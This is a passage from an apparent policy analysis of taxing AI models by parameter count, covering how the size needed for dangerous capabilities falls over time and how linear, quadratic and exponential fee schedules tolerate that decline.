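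For someone worried about harm, this is less comforting than it sounds, because real attacks often give no partial credit. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may get nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model with 100 billion parameters fails at 10% of the steps, and that every tenfold increase in size halves the failure rate. If the steps are independent and a single failure ends the attack, the results are:

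| Parameters | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 90% | 3% |
| 1 trillion | 95% | 19% |
| 10 trillion | 97.5% | 44% |

The chance of a complete attack rises 13-fold as the model grows 100-fold. The increase is large but gradual, so there is no obvious size at which to draw a line. Repeated attempts make the line even harder to draw. With 100 independent tries, the smallest of these models would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, although early failures might reveal the attacker to an alert defender.

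Du, Zeng and colleagues later found, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), that even with smoother scoring, performance on certain tasks stayed at chance level until a model's loss fell below a particular value. That value was about the same for models of different sizes. Developers can, within limits, reach a given loss with a smaller model and more text, so a sharp threshold in loss doesn't produce a sharp threshold in parameters.

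Persuasion shows no threshold. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive effect rose by less than two points for each tenfold increase in compute. A legislator would have to decide how much persuasiveness is too much, which measurement can't determine. The same is true of the success rate in the illustration above. Even if the government knew exactly what models of every size can do, N* would depend partly on how much risk it accepts.

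### Lines that campaigners have drawn

Campaigners have proposed thresholds, usually based on the size of a well-known model. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee their safety. It counts a system as more powerful if it has over 10¹² parameters, if its training took over 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developer expects it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Supporters concede that these numbers could be too strict or too lax, but defend them as a precaution.

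The lines fit GPT-4 itself badly, since its estimated 1.8 trillion parameters and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP put it over both. The two lines also catch different models. A standard model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would cross the compute line at about 290 billion parameters, and with a trillion parameters it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The parameter line therefore matters mainly for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, is over the parameter line with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the usual formula gives a minimum of 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training, just under the compute line.

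GLM-5.2 is under PauseAI's parameter limit and, going by the published figures for GLM-5, probably under the compute limit too. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal in general ability to a model from December 2025, more than two and a half years newer than GPT-4. Only PauseAI's third criterion, capability, would clearly stop it.

PauseAI proposes a second, much lower threshold. Training runs above a certain size would need approval from an international agency, and the group suggests one billion parameters, which is also the size of Karpathy's core. PauseAI doesn't expect size limits to last, either. It foresees a time when someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, and suggests restricting the publication of more efficient algorithms and further advances in hardware. Daniel Tan objects in a forum comment that the proposal dates from a time when progress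 came from bigger training runs, and that more of it now comes from inference compute.

Other proposals use training compute alone. Aguirre puts the critical region at about 10²⁵ FLOP, because GPT-4 took roughly that much and he thinks the next steps up could produce models that exceed human ability. *Article IV* of a draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would leave runs below 10²² FLOP free of oversight and allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP only as special exceptions. At 20 tokens per parameter, standard models trained with those amounts of compute would have about 9 billion and 91 billion parameters. The larger figure is less than a tenth of PauseAI's figure of a trillion parameters, although both proposals are meant to prevent the same thing.

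## How fast the required size falls

PauseAI's limit of a trillion parameters, like every other threshold described so far, stays fixed until somebody amends it. Meanwhile, the required size N* keeps falling, because researchers find ways to get the same ability out of fewer parameters. Most people who have tried to measure the decline think it is fast, but the main estimates of how long N* takes to halve range from a little over three months to about fifteen months.

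None of these studies measures N* for a dangerous capability. That would take a series of models released over several years, each the smallest at the time that could pass the same test, such as breaking into The Last Ones. The studies use exam-style benchmarks, and most count training compute instead of parameters.

### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, studied parameters directly. They compare each model with a standard set of reference models and work out how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. The calculation has four steps:

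1. They train six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of text. From the results they fit a scaling law like the one by Hoffmann and colleagues, except that they measure the loss only on answers to test questions.
2. Models this small mostly guess at random on the tests themselves. To convert loss into test scores, the researchers therefore use larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 family and fit an S-shaped curve.
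3. They take the score of the model they want to judge and read the matching loss off the curve. The scaling law then gives the size at which a reference model, trained on one trillion tokens, would have that loss. This is the model's effective size.
4. They divide the effective size by the actual size, which gives the capability density. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

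Xiao and colleagues did this for 29 open-weight base models, meaning models without further training in following instructions. They used five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning puzzles (BBH), mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The record densities lie close to the line

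ln ρ_max = A × t + B

where ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the time in days. The fitted value of A is about 0.0073, so the record doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 = 95 days. (The paper also rounds A to 0.007, which gives the better-known figure of 3.3 months.) In one example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B, a model four months older, with 35% of the parameters.

A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling about every 3.5 months. The trend therefore held when the researchers added newer models. At 3.3 months per doubling, the size needed for a given score falls about 12-fold a year.

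### How far to trust it

Some of that decline probably comes from training on data similar to the tests. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because their training data may resemble the test questions, but they admit that many developers now mix such data into the main training run too. If newer models were trained on more of it than older ones, their density looks higher than it is.

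Some of the rise in density also comes from more training text. Step 3 fixes the reference model's training text at one trillion tokens, while Llama-1 had 1.4 trillion and Llama-3 had 15 trillion. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, so its density would be 2.9 without any improvement in method. More text can't be the main explanation, though, because going from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens accounts for a factor of about 2.5, and the record density rose more than 30-fold. Xiao and colleagues also credit better-cleaned text. Whether the gain comes from more text or better methods matters little for a tax on size, since a developer who can afford the extra text gets a smaller model either way.

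The choice of reference models is harder to assess. A different set that doubled every effective size would leave the growth rate unchanged, but a set in which loss fell more slowly with size would raise it, because the same gain in score would correspond to a larger multiple in size. For example, halving the scaling law's exponent for parameters would square the ratio of densities between two models of equal size, which would halve the doubling time. The reference models were also trained on the same text as MiniCPM-3-4B, which is one of the densest models in the study and comes from the same research group. An independent group should repeat the analysis with its own reference models.

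The most serious limitation for the tax is scale. The record densities belong to models with a few billion parameters, and the largest reference model has less than one billion. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model Xiao and colleagues measured, was not among the densest. They suggest that nobody can afford to fully optimise the training of such a large model. If so, large models have more room to shrink than small ones. But the study can't show that a trillion-parameter model will shrink at the same rate as a four-billion-parameter one.

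The law also doesn't extend to stored facts, for which Li found no significant gain over time. Benjamin and Lawrence got the same result in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* after allowing for differences between developers and between model families. They point out, though, that Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall.

Xiao and colleagues' figures leave out whatever a small model gains from extra inference compute, an omission that works in the opposite direction. The tests used base models with simple prompts and no long reasoning.

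### Estimates in training compute

Most other researchers measure how much less training compute a given level of capability takes each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two methods. One is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with record-low compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a single equation that relates capability to compute and time. The lines are often fitted to only a handful of models, and some give absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The equations give steadier estimates, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions.

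The classic estimate, published by Anson Ho and others in 2024, is threefold a year. It is based on models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the main training run. Their equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which Epoch AI's newsletter now calls "clearly false". If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation would attribute some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimate would be too low. If developers with little compute have the best methods, the estimate would be too high. The newsletter cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

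Several other figures are close to the classic one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold based on the prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure. Single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they first combined 38 of them into one capability scale for 179 models. Then they used the equation

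capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute with unchanged methods, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from three generations of Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

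The result depends heavily on k, an estimate based on only twelve models. With the slope of the Llama 2 family alone, the required size falls fourfold a year, and with that of Llama 3.1 it falls twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1- to 50-fold. The bottom of that range would mean no progress, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of this section.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, draws a line through record-low compute for models released between 2023 and 2025 at each of a dozen levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average that weights the levels subjectively falls 57-fold, which the title rounds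 to 60.

These numbers are fragile. The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One commenter objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3 were inefficient, so later models that matched them would look like breakthroughs. Without those two, the weighted average drops to 44-fold, but the median stays at 16-fold. The commenter also noted that later models are more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the computation from training to use, and to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind. Even so, the commenter forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one level of the index. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 20-fold a year as the author's expectation, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

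Epoch AI's newsletter estimates the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that the number might change from one day to the next. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it leaves the regulator with a range whose top is 25 times its bottom.

### Reaching an ability first and matching it later

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much more capable the leading developer's models would become with better methods and the same compute. Others measure how little compute somebody else needs to match an ability that a leading model already has, which the MIRI analysis calls catch-up.

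Catching up is usually easier than getting there first. The follower knows the ability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. The follower can also train on the leader's outputs, and its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the leader's model.

The set of models studied by Mertens and colleagues yields approximately the classic estimate, the newer one or the MIRI one, depending on what is measured. Improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods of the study, or about 3.5-fold a year. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about 26 months, or sixfold a year. Including small developers makes the fall close to 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year, although Mertens and colleagues mention this result without showing the analysis.

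For a regulator, the record-low figures are a closer guide to N* than the average for the field, because N* is by definition a minimum. But the record-low rates are probably too fast for an ability as demanding as a complete network attack. The more models one searches for a record, the more likely one is to find a small model that happens to be good at that particular test and little else.

How fast N* falls also depends on whether the tax works. If the tax keeps everyone from building a model with some new dangerous ability, other developers have no outputs from such a model to train on, and N* for that ability falls at the slower rate. Once one developer builds such a model, whether by paying the tax, avoiding it or training abroad, N* falls at the faster rate for everyone with access to its outputs.

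### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small networks with older and newer methods. The main comparison is between the LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which nearly all of them use now. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold.

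Two changes account for nearly all of that saving. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes 72% of it on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, adds that most of the other innovations the group tested gave small savings that don't grow with scale and total less than tenfold.

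The extrapolation is risky because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred thousand times less than the scale of the headline figure. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, better data probably explains much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Their designs aren't different enough to explain a gain that large. In that time, developers have also gone from raw web pages to heavily filtered and partly artificial text, and they spend billions on it.

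If the finding about scale holds, much of the measured progress would come from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, and a tax that stopped the runs from growing would slow that progress. N* would also fall unevenly, changing little for years and then dropping suddenly when somebody found an advance as important as the Transformer. A government that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year would be too strict before the drop and far too lax after it.

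### From compute to size

For a tax on size, these rates must be converted from compute to parameters. If developers keep the number of training tokens in proportion to size, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, size is proportional to the square root of compute. The size needed for an ability then takes twice as long to halve as the compute needed. For example, if the compute falls threefold in a year, the size falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

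| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in size | Halving time of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI analysis, median | 16-fold | 4-fold | 6 months |
| MIRI analysis, weighted average | 60-fold | 7.7-fold | 4 months |
| Densing Law | (not measured) | 12-fold | 3.3 months |

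The required model size falls by the same factor in two years as the required compute does in one. A threshold that was exactly right when set would be three times too high two years later on the slowest of these estimates, and about 150 times too high on the fastest.

The last row doesn't fit the others. If training tokens had stayed in proportion to size, a 12-fold yearly fall in size would have meant a fall of about 150-fold in compute, well above even the MIRI average. The most likely explanation is that developers of small models used more and more tokens per parameter, so size fell faster than compute.

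The clearest case of this is Chinchilla, which took as much compute to train as Gopher but has a quarter of the parameters. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a more recent example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, with roughly a ninth of the parameters.

The conversion can also be wrong in the other direction. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Under the square-root rule, it would be almost six times smaller than its teacher, but it is only 40% smaller. Training compute also falls more than size whenever better data lets a developer train a model of unchanged size on less text.

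In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can cut compute by activating fewer experts per token while keeping the total number of parameters the same or even raising it. If a tax counts total parameters, N* might therefore stay the same while the cost of building a dangerous model falls sharply.

The table therefore gives a plausible range, and the true halving time could lie outside it. If scale-dependent methods were the only source of gains, for instance, the required compute would fall only 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, and the required size would halve every 21 months. Still, nearly all the evidence is against a constant N*. The third premise is defensible only in its weaker form, that N* changes slowly enough for the tax to be adjusted in time.

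### When the model fits on one graphics card

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on training would probably stop working once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Consumer cards will be able to run such a model much sooner, because running a model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it. From then on, anyone with a copy of the model can use it at home.

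A high-end gaming card has 32 GB of memory, enough at four bits per parameter for a model with around 50 billion parameters and some working memory. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so it would have to shrink 15-fold, or just under four halvings, to fit. At the Densing Law's rate, a model as good as GLM-5.2 at short cyber tasks would fit on the card after about 13 months. At the slowest rate in the table, this would take almost five years. Closed models reached that level of skill about four months before GLM-5.2, so the total lag behind the frontier would be between a year and a half and a little over five years.

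The required size has sometimes fallen faster on benchmarks. In the MIRI analysis, the line for an index score of 25 begins in July 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B, one of the best open-weight models of its day. The line ends in July 2025, and one of the models that determine its slope is EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which has about 340 times fewer parameters than Llama. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 2.4 GB, so it fits easily on an ordinary graphics card. The commenter who pointed this out had "no idea what's going on with that model", and one possible explanation is that it was tuned to the benchmarks. A single case doesn't establish a 340-fold yearly decline, but it shows that within a year a small model can match a very large one on an average of ten tests, whether or not the two are equally useful for anything else.

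Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government can lower a threshold that has become too high, but it can't make people forget a published method.

### AI systems that do the research

The trends above come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over a large share of it, N* could fall faster than any of these trends suggest.

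The published estimates can't show whether this has begun, because their data end in 2025 at the latest and none of them separates the contribution of AI systems from that of human researchers. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in the most capable models and found one in April 2024, after which capability rose almost twice as fast. They connect the faster progress with reasoning models, which appeared later that year, and not with automated research. Their test also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

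Whether automation would lead to runaway progress depends on how much additional research effort raises the efficiency of AI software. If doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, progress speeds up, because better software lets the same chips do more research and each round improves the software by more than the last. If doubling the effort less than doubles efficiency, each round brings a smaller improvement and the process fades. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, but some are based on software progress of only threefold a year, and a higher rate would make acceleration more likely.

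The finding about scale is the best reason for doubt. If the most valuable methods only show their benefits in very large training runs, an AI system with thousands of ideas and a limited supply of chips can't easily tell which ones are good. A tax that kept training runs small would make this even harder. But it would do little to slow improvements that human or AI researchers can test on small models, such as cleaner data or better distillation, which lower N* most directly.

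## How exact the dangerous size must be known

A fall in N* defeats the tax only if it makes the fee on a dangerous model affordable. Sammet and Wale give the example of a $1 trillion fee on a model just large enough for AGI, followed by an advance that halves the size needed. A linear fee would fall to $500 billion, which should still stop everyone. A strongly convex fee, which rises faster and faster with size, might by their account fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million, which any company able to train such a model could easily pay.

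The example leaves open how large an advance each schedule could absorb, and how soon one that large would arrive.

### Tolerance under four schedules

Let N₀ be the estimate of N* that the government writes into the law, F the fee on a model of that size, and L the lowest fee that deters every developer. As methods improve, N* falls below N₀, and the fee on a model of size N* falls too. The tolerance, k, is N₀ divided by the size at which the fee falls to L.

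Take F = $1 trillion, as in Sammet and Wale's example, and assume that any fee above L = $50 billion deters. The tax then works until the fee on a dangerous model has fallen to 5% of its original level. With the amount of training data held fixed, the four schedules give these results:

- Linear: the fee is F × N/N₀. It reaches 5% of F at a twentieth of N₀, so k = 20.
- Linear with an exemption: models below N₀/10 pay nothing, and larger ones pay F × (N/N₀ − 0.1)/0.9. The fee reaches 5% of F at N/N₀ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so k = 6.9.
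- Quadratic: the fee is F × (N/N₀)². It reaches 5% of F at N/N₀ = √0.05 = 0.224, so k = 4.5.
- Exponential: the fee is F × exp[−27.6(1 − N/N₀)]. The constant 27.6 makes the fee fall a million-fold when size halves, as in the example. The fee reaches 5% of F when 27.6(1 − N/N₀) = ln 20, or N/N₀ = 0.89, so k = 1.12.

A developer who cuts a model's size by 11% therefore escapes the exponential tax. If the law counted active parameters, a change in the counting rule could also let a model escape the tax, because leaving out the embedding and output layers cuts Mistral Small 4's count by 25%.

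Sammet and Wale also describe another exemption, in which the fee for a model above the threshold applies to all its parameters, not only the excess. With the threshold at N₀/10, the fee jumps from zero to $100 billion at that size, and the tolerance is 10 instead of 6.9.

### From tolerance to time

If N* halves every h months, a tolerance of k lasts h × log₂ k months. Here h is either 3.3 months, from the Densing Law of Xiao and colleagues, or 15 months, from a threefold yearly fall in compute. These are the ends of the range in the previous section.

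A deterrent level of $50 billion may be too low, because the largest technology companies now spend roughly $200 billion a year. The table therefore gives results for both $50 billion and $200 billion. The first time in each range is for the fast halving time and the second is for the slow one.

| Schedule | Tolerance if $50 billion deters | How long it lasts | Tolerance if it takes $200 billion | How long it lasts |
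|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 14–65 months | 5 | 8–35 months |
| Linear, exempt below N₀/10 | 6.9 | 9–42 months | 3.6 | 6–28 months |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 7–32 months | 2.2 | 4–17 months |
| Exponential | 1.12 | 17 days–2.5 months | 1.06 | 9 days–1.3 months |

The middle rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed falls sixfold each year. At that rate, the dangerous size halves about every nine months. At the lower deterrent level, the linear schedule would then last a little over three years, the quadratic about 20 months and the exponential six weeks.

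*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) provides some independent support for the fast end of the range. It uses scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. For each date and score, Puri calculated the 25th-percentile size of the models that had beaten that score. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year, or halved every 3.6 months. Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, in which case the true rate is slower.

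The slow end depends on how progress divides between parameters and data. The classic estimate by Anson Ho and others, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), uses the relation

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_C, T_N and T_D are the times in which better methods halve the compute, the parameters and the data needed for the same performance. The estimate for T_C is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. If parameters and data share the gain equally, the required size halves every 16.8 months. If better methods save only parameters, it halves every 8.4 months, and if they save only data, it doesn't fall at all.

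This relation also shows that 65 months is too long for the linear schedule. The slow halving time applies only if developers cut training text in proportion to model size, while the tolerance of 20 applies only if the text stays the same. Sammet and Wale's fee is proportional to data as well as parameters, so if both halve, the linear fee falls to a quarter. The linear schedule would then last 32 months, the exempted one 28 and the quadratic one 22. The exponential schedule's duration hardly changes, because nearly all of the fall in its fee comes from size. The fast halving time needs no such correction, because developers of small models have tended to use more text per parameter.

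Tolerance depends on F and L only through their ratio, so a government can make up for richer developers by raising the fee. With F at $10 trillion and L at $50 billion, the linear tolerance rises to 200, the quadratic to 14, and the exponential only to 1.24. With the exemption, tolerance cannot exceed 10, since no fee applies below N₀/10.

### GPT-4 as a historical test

OpenAI's models allow a rough check on these figures. The Decoder gives a reported size of 1.8 trillion parameters for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, has at least similar ability, and Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates its size at around 200 billion parameters. That is a ninefold drop, or one halving every 4.4 months.

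Suppose a government had judged GPT-4 dangerous at its release and set the fee at $1 trillion for 1.8 trillion parameters. With the same amount of training data, GPT-4o would have owed:

| Schedule | 200 billion parameters | If GPT-4o has 400 billion | If GPT-4o has 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $111 billion | $222 billion | $56 billion |
| Linear, exempt below N₀/10 | $12 billion | $136 billion | nothing |
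| Quadratic | $12 billion | $49 billion | $3 billion |
| Exponential | $22 | $475 | $5 |

The other two columns are there because Epoch AI says its estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Only the linear fee stays above $50 billion in every column, and no schedule reaches $200 billion at the central estimate.

This comparison uses a single pair of models, chosen because the newer one is so much smaller, and neither size is official. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4o on more text, which would raise all the fees. If the tax had prevented GPT-4, GPT-4o might have come later or not at all. Still, under three of the four schedules, a fee that looked prohibitive in March 2023 could have become affordable before a typical legislature had reviewed it.

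### What tolerance costs

The linear schedule is the most tolerant of the four and also by far the hardest on small models. These are the fees on smaller models that train on the same data:

| Schedule | A tenth of N₀ | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Linear, exempt below N₀/10 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Quadratic | $10 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
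| Exponential | $16 | $1.36 | $1.06 |

If N₀ were the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the developer of a model a thousandth of that size, small enough to run on a phone, would owe $1 billion under the linear schedule. Small models are often trained on less text, which reduces the fee. If the model were also trained on a thousandth as much text, the linear fee would be $1 million. But companies that sell small models tend to train them on a great deal of text, so they would pay nearly the full $1 billion.

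A schedule that tolerates error therefore has to tax some harmless models. To still work after a 20-fold fall in N*, it must already charge a prohibitive fee on every model between N₀/20 and N₀, though none of them is dangerous yet. With N₀ at 2.8 trillion parameters, that range starts at 140 billion and includes ordinary commercial products such as Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

However, deterrence doesn't require any fee below N₀/20. A law could exempt models under that threshold and charge larger ones the full linear fee on all their parameters. Its tolerance would still be 20, as under the plain linear schedule, and the developer of the phone-sized model would owe nothing. But if N* fell below the threshold, the fee on a dangerous model would drop from $50 billion to zero at once, whereas under the plain linear schedule it would decline gradually. Developers would also have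 a strong reason to build models just under the threshold. Such a law is closer to a cap than to a price, and the next section applies economists' theory of when each works better.

For some harms, there may be no acceptable limit. Puri simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns that use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and compared them with ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and filtering spam. Every ordinary task needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work. Puri measured processing power rather than model size, and these harms are smaller than the ones the tax is meant to prevent. But the comparison shows that a government could lower a limit a long way and still restrict mostly legitimate users.

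### When the first estimate is uncertain

All these figures assume that N₀ was right on the day the law took effect. To allow for error, suppose that the logarithm of N* follows a normal distribution around the government's median estimate M, with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude. For a 95% chance that the line is no higher than the true N*, the government must set it at

M ÷ 10^(1.645σ)

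With σ = 0.3, that is about 3 times below the median. With σ = 1, it is 44 times below.

A σ of 0.3 would be remarkably good for a model that doesn't exist yet and so can't be questioned. Li estimates the size of an existing closed model about that precisely (a 90% interval of 3.2-fold in either direction) after asking it more than a thousand questions.

The published estimates of N* are much further apart. For cyber attack, the plausible range runs from Karpathy's one billion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Treating this range as a 90% interval gives a σ of 1.05. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 53 billion, but a government that wanted 95% confidence would have to lower its threshold to one billion, which is smaller than most language models people use.

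For transformative AI, Cotra gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Read in the same way, this range gives a σ of 1.2 and a margin of about 100. That would lower the line from her central estimate of 300 trillion parameters to 3 trillion, only slightly above Kimi K3's size. If the genome figure is a serious possibility too, the spread is about eight orders of magnitude and the margin about 10,000, which puts the line at 30 billion parameters. Reading these ranges as 90% intervals is a simplification, but any other reasonable reading would also give a large margin.

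The linear fee depends on data as well as size, so it is also affected by uncertainty about the required training compute, which is even greater. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that her model's answer for the compute needed "spans about 22 orders of magnitude". A tolerance of a factor of 20 covers only 1.3 orders of magnitude. Much of the spread comes from not knowing how much experience a model needs before its developer can tell whether a change has improved it. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra allows for anything from one second of experience to 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

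Tolerance can partly replace a safety margin, because a fee that remains prohibitive below N₀ also protects against an N₀ that was set too high from the start. The next table shows the chance that each fee deters at first if the government uses its median estimate as N₀. The last column gives the factor by which N₀ must be below the median for a 95% chance. Both figures assume that a fee of $50 billion deters.

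| Schedule | Chance if σ = 0.3 | Chance if σ = 1 | Margin needed if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | over 99.9% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Linear, exempt below N₀/10 | 99.7% | 80% | 6.4 |
| Quadratic | 98% | 74% | 9.9 |
| Exponential | 57% | 52% | 39 |

The exponential schedule does little better than a coin toss even when the government knows the dangerous size, N*, to within a factor of two or so. The linear schedule would work with a very rough estimate of N*, at least on the first day.

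### How often the line would need revising

An error in the first estimate and a later fall in N* use up the same tolerance. With σ = 0.3 and 95% confidence, allowing for the estimation error uses up a factor of 3.1. The linear schedule then has a factor of 6.4 left, which the fall in N* would use up in 9 to 40 months. The exempted schedule has 2.2 left, enough for 4 to 17 months, and the quadratic one has 1.4, enough for 2 to 8 months. The exponential schedule has no tolerance left, so its N₀ must start well below the median. With σ = 1, none of the four schedules has any left.

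This time has to cover the whole revision cycle. Someone must test recent models, the government must agree on a new figure and give notice of it, and that figure stays in force until the next one replaces it. If revisions are annual and take a year to prepare, the evidence behind the current figure is two years old when the next one takes effect. Over two years, N* falls 3-fold at the slow rate and about 155-fold at the fast one.

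At the slow rate, every schedule except the exponential one can tolerate a 3-fold fall in the dangerous size. If the first estimate also needs a margin of 3.1, the total is 9.4, which only the linear schedule can tolerate. No schedule in the table can tolerate a 155-fold fall. At the fast rate, an exponential tax would need a new figure every 17 days. Training a large model takes longer than that, so a developer couldn't know the fee before starting.

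A law could avoid the delay by lowering the line automatically every month, but it would then depend on a forecast of how fast N* falls. Suppose the forecast is that N* halves every nine months. After two years, the line has dropped 6.3-fold. If N* actually halved every 3.3 months, the line is 24 times too high, a larger error than even the linear schedule allows. If N* halved every 15 months, the line is about half as high as it should be, and the tax falls on models that pose no danger.

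*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that progress may also come in jumps, and a single jump can use up a tax schedule's whole margin of error. *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculates that the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. If a government had set an exponential fee that reached $1 trillion at Gopher's size and training data, the smaller Chinchilla would have owed about $4,800. Any developer could read the Chinchilla result, so its publication alone would have made the tax ineffective.

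The rate may also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that do part of the research that improves them, holding the number of chips and human researchers constant. Progress in the model keeps accelerating only if two rates of return are both above one. The tighter constraint is the return on efficiency, which is the number of times research output per unit of compute doubles when total research effort doubles. The paper estimates this return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains. The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could prevent the acceleration. If progress did accelerate, each revision would have to come sooner than the last.

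One commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested tying the line to the leading models, for instance by taxing any model with at least 30% of the parameters of the state of the art. Such a line would need no new legislation, but it rises when a developer releases a larger model, even though N* keeps falling. With Kimi K3 as the reference, the line would be at 840 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, would be exempt.

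A line for dangers that depend mainly on stored facts would last longer. In Li's data, models of a given size improved so slowly at recalling obscure facts that the size needed for a fixed score would take almost three years to halve, if it is falling at all. At that rate, a quadratic schedule would last about six years, and even an exponential one would last nearly six months. But a single tax on size has to cover every dangerous capability, so the government must revise it often enough to keep up with the capability whose required size falls fastest.

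## When a tax on an imperfect measure works

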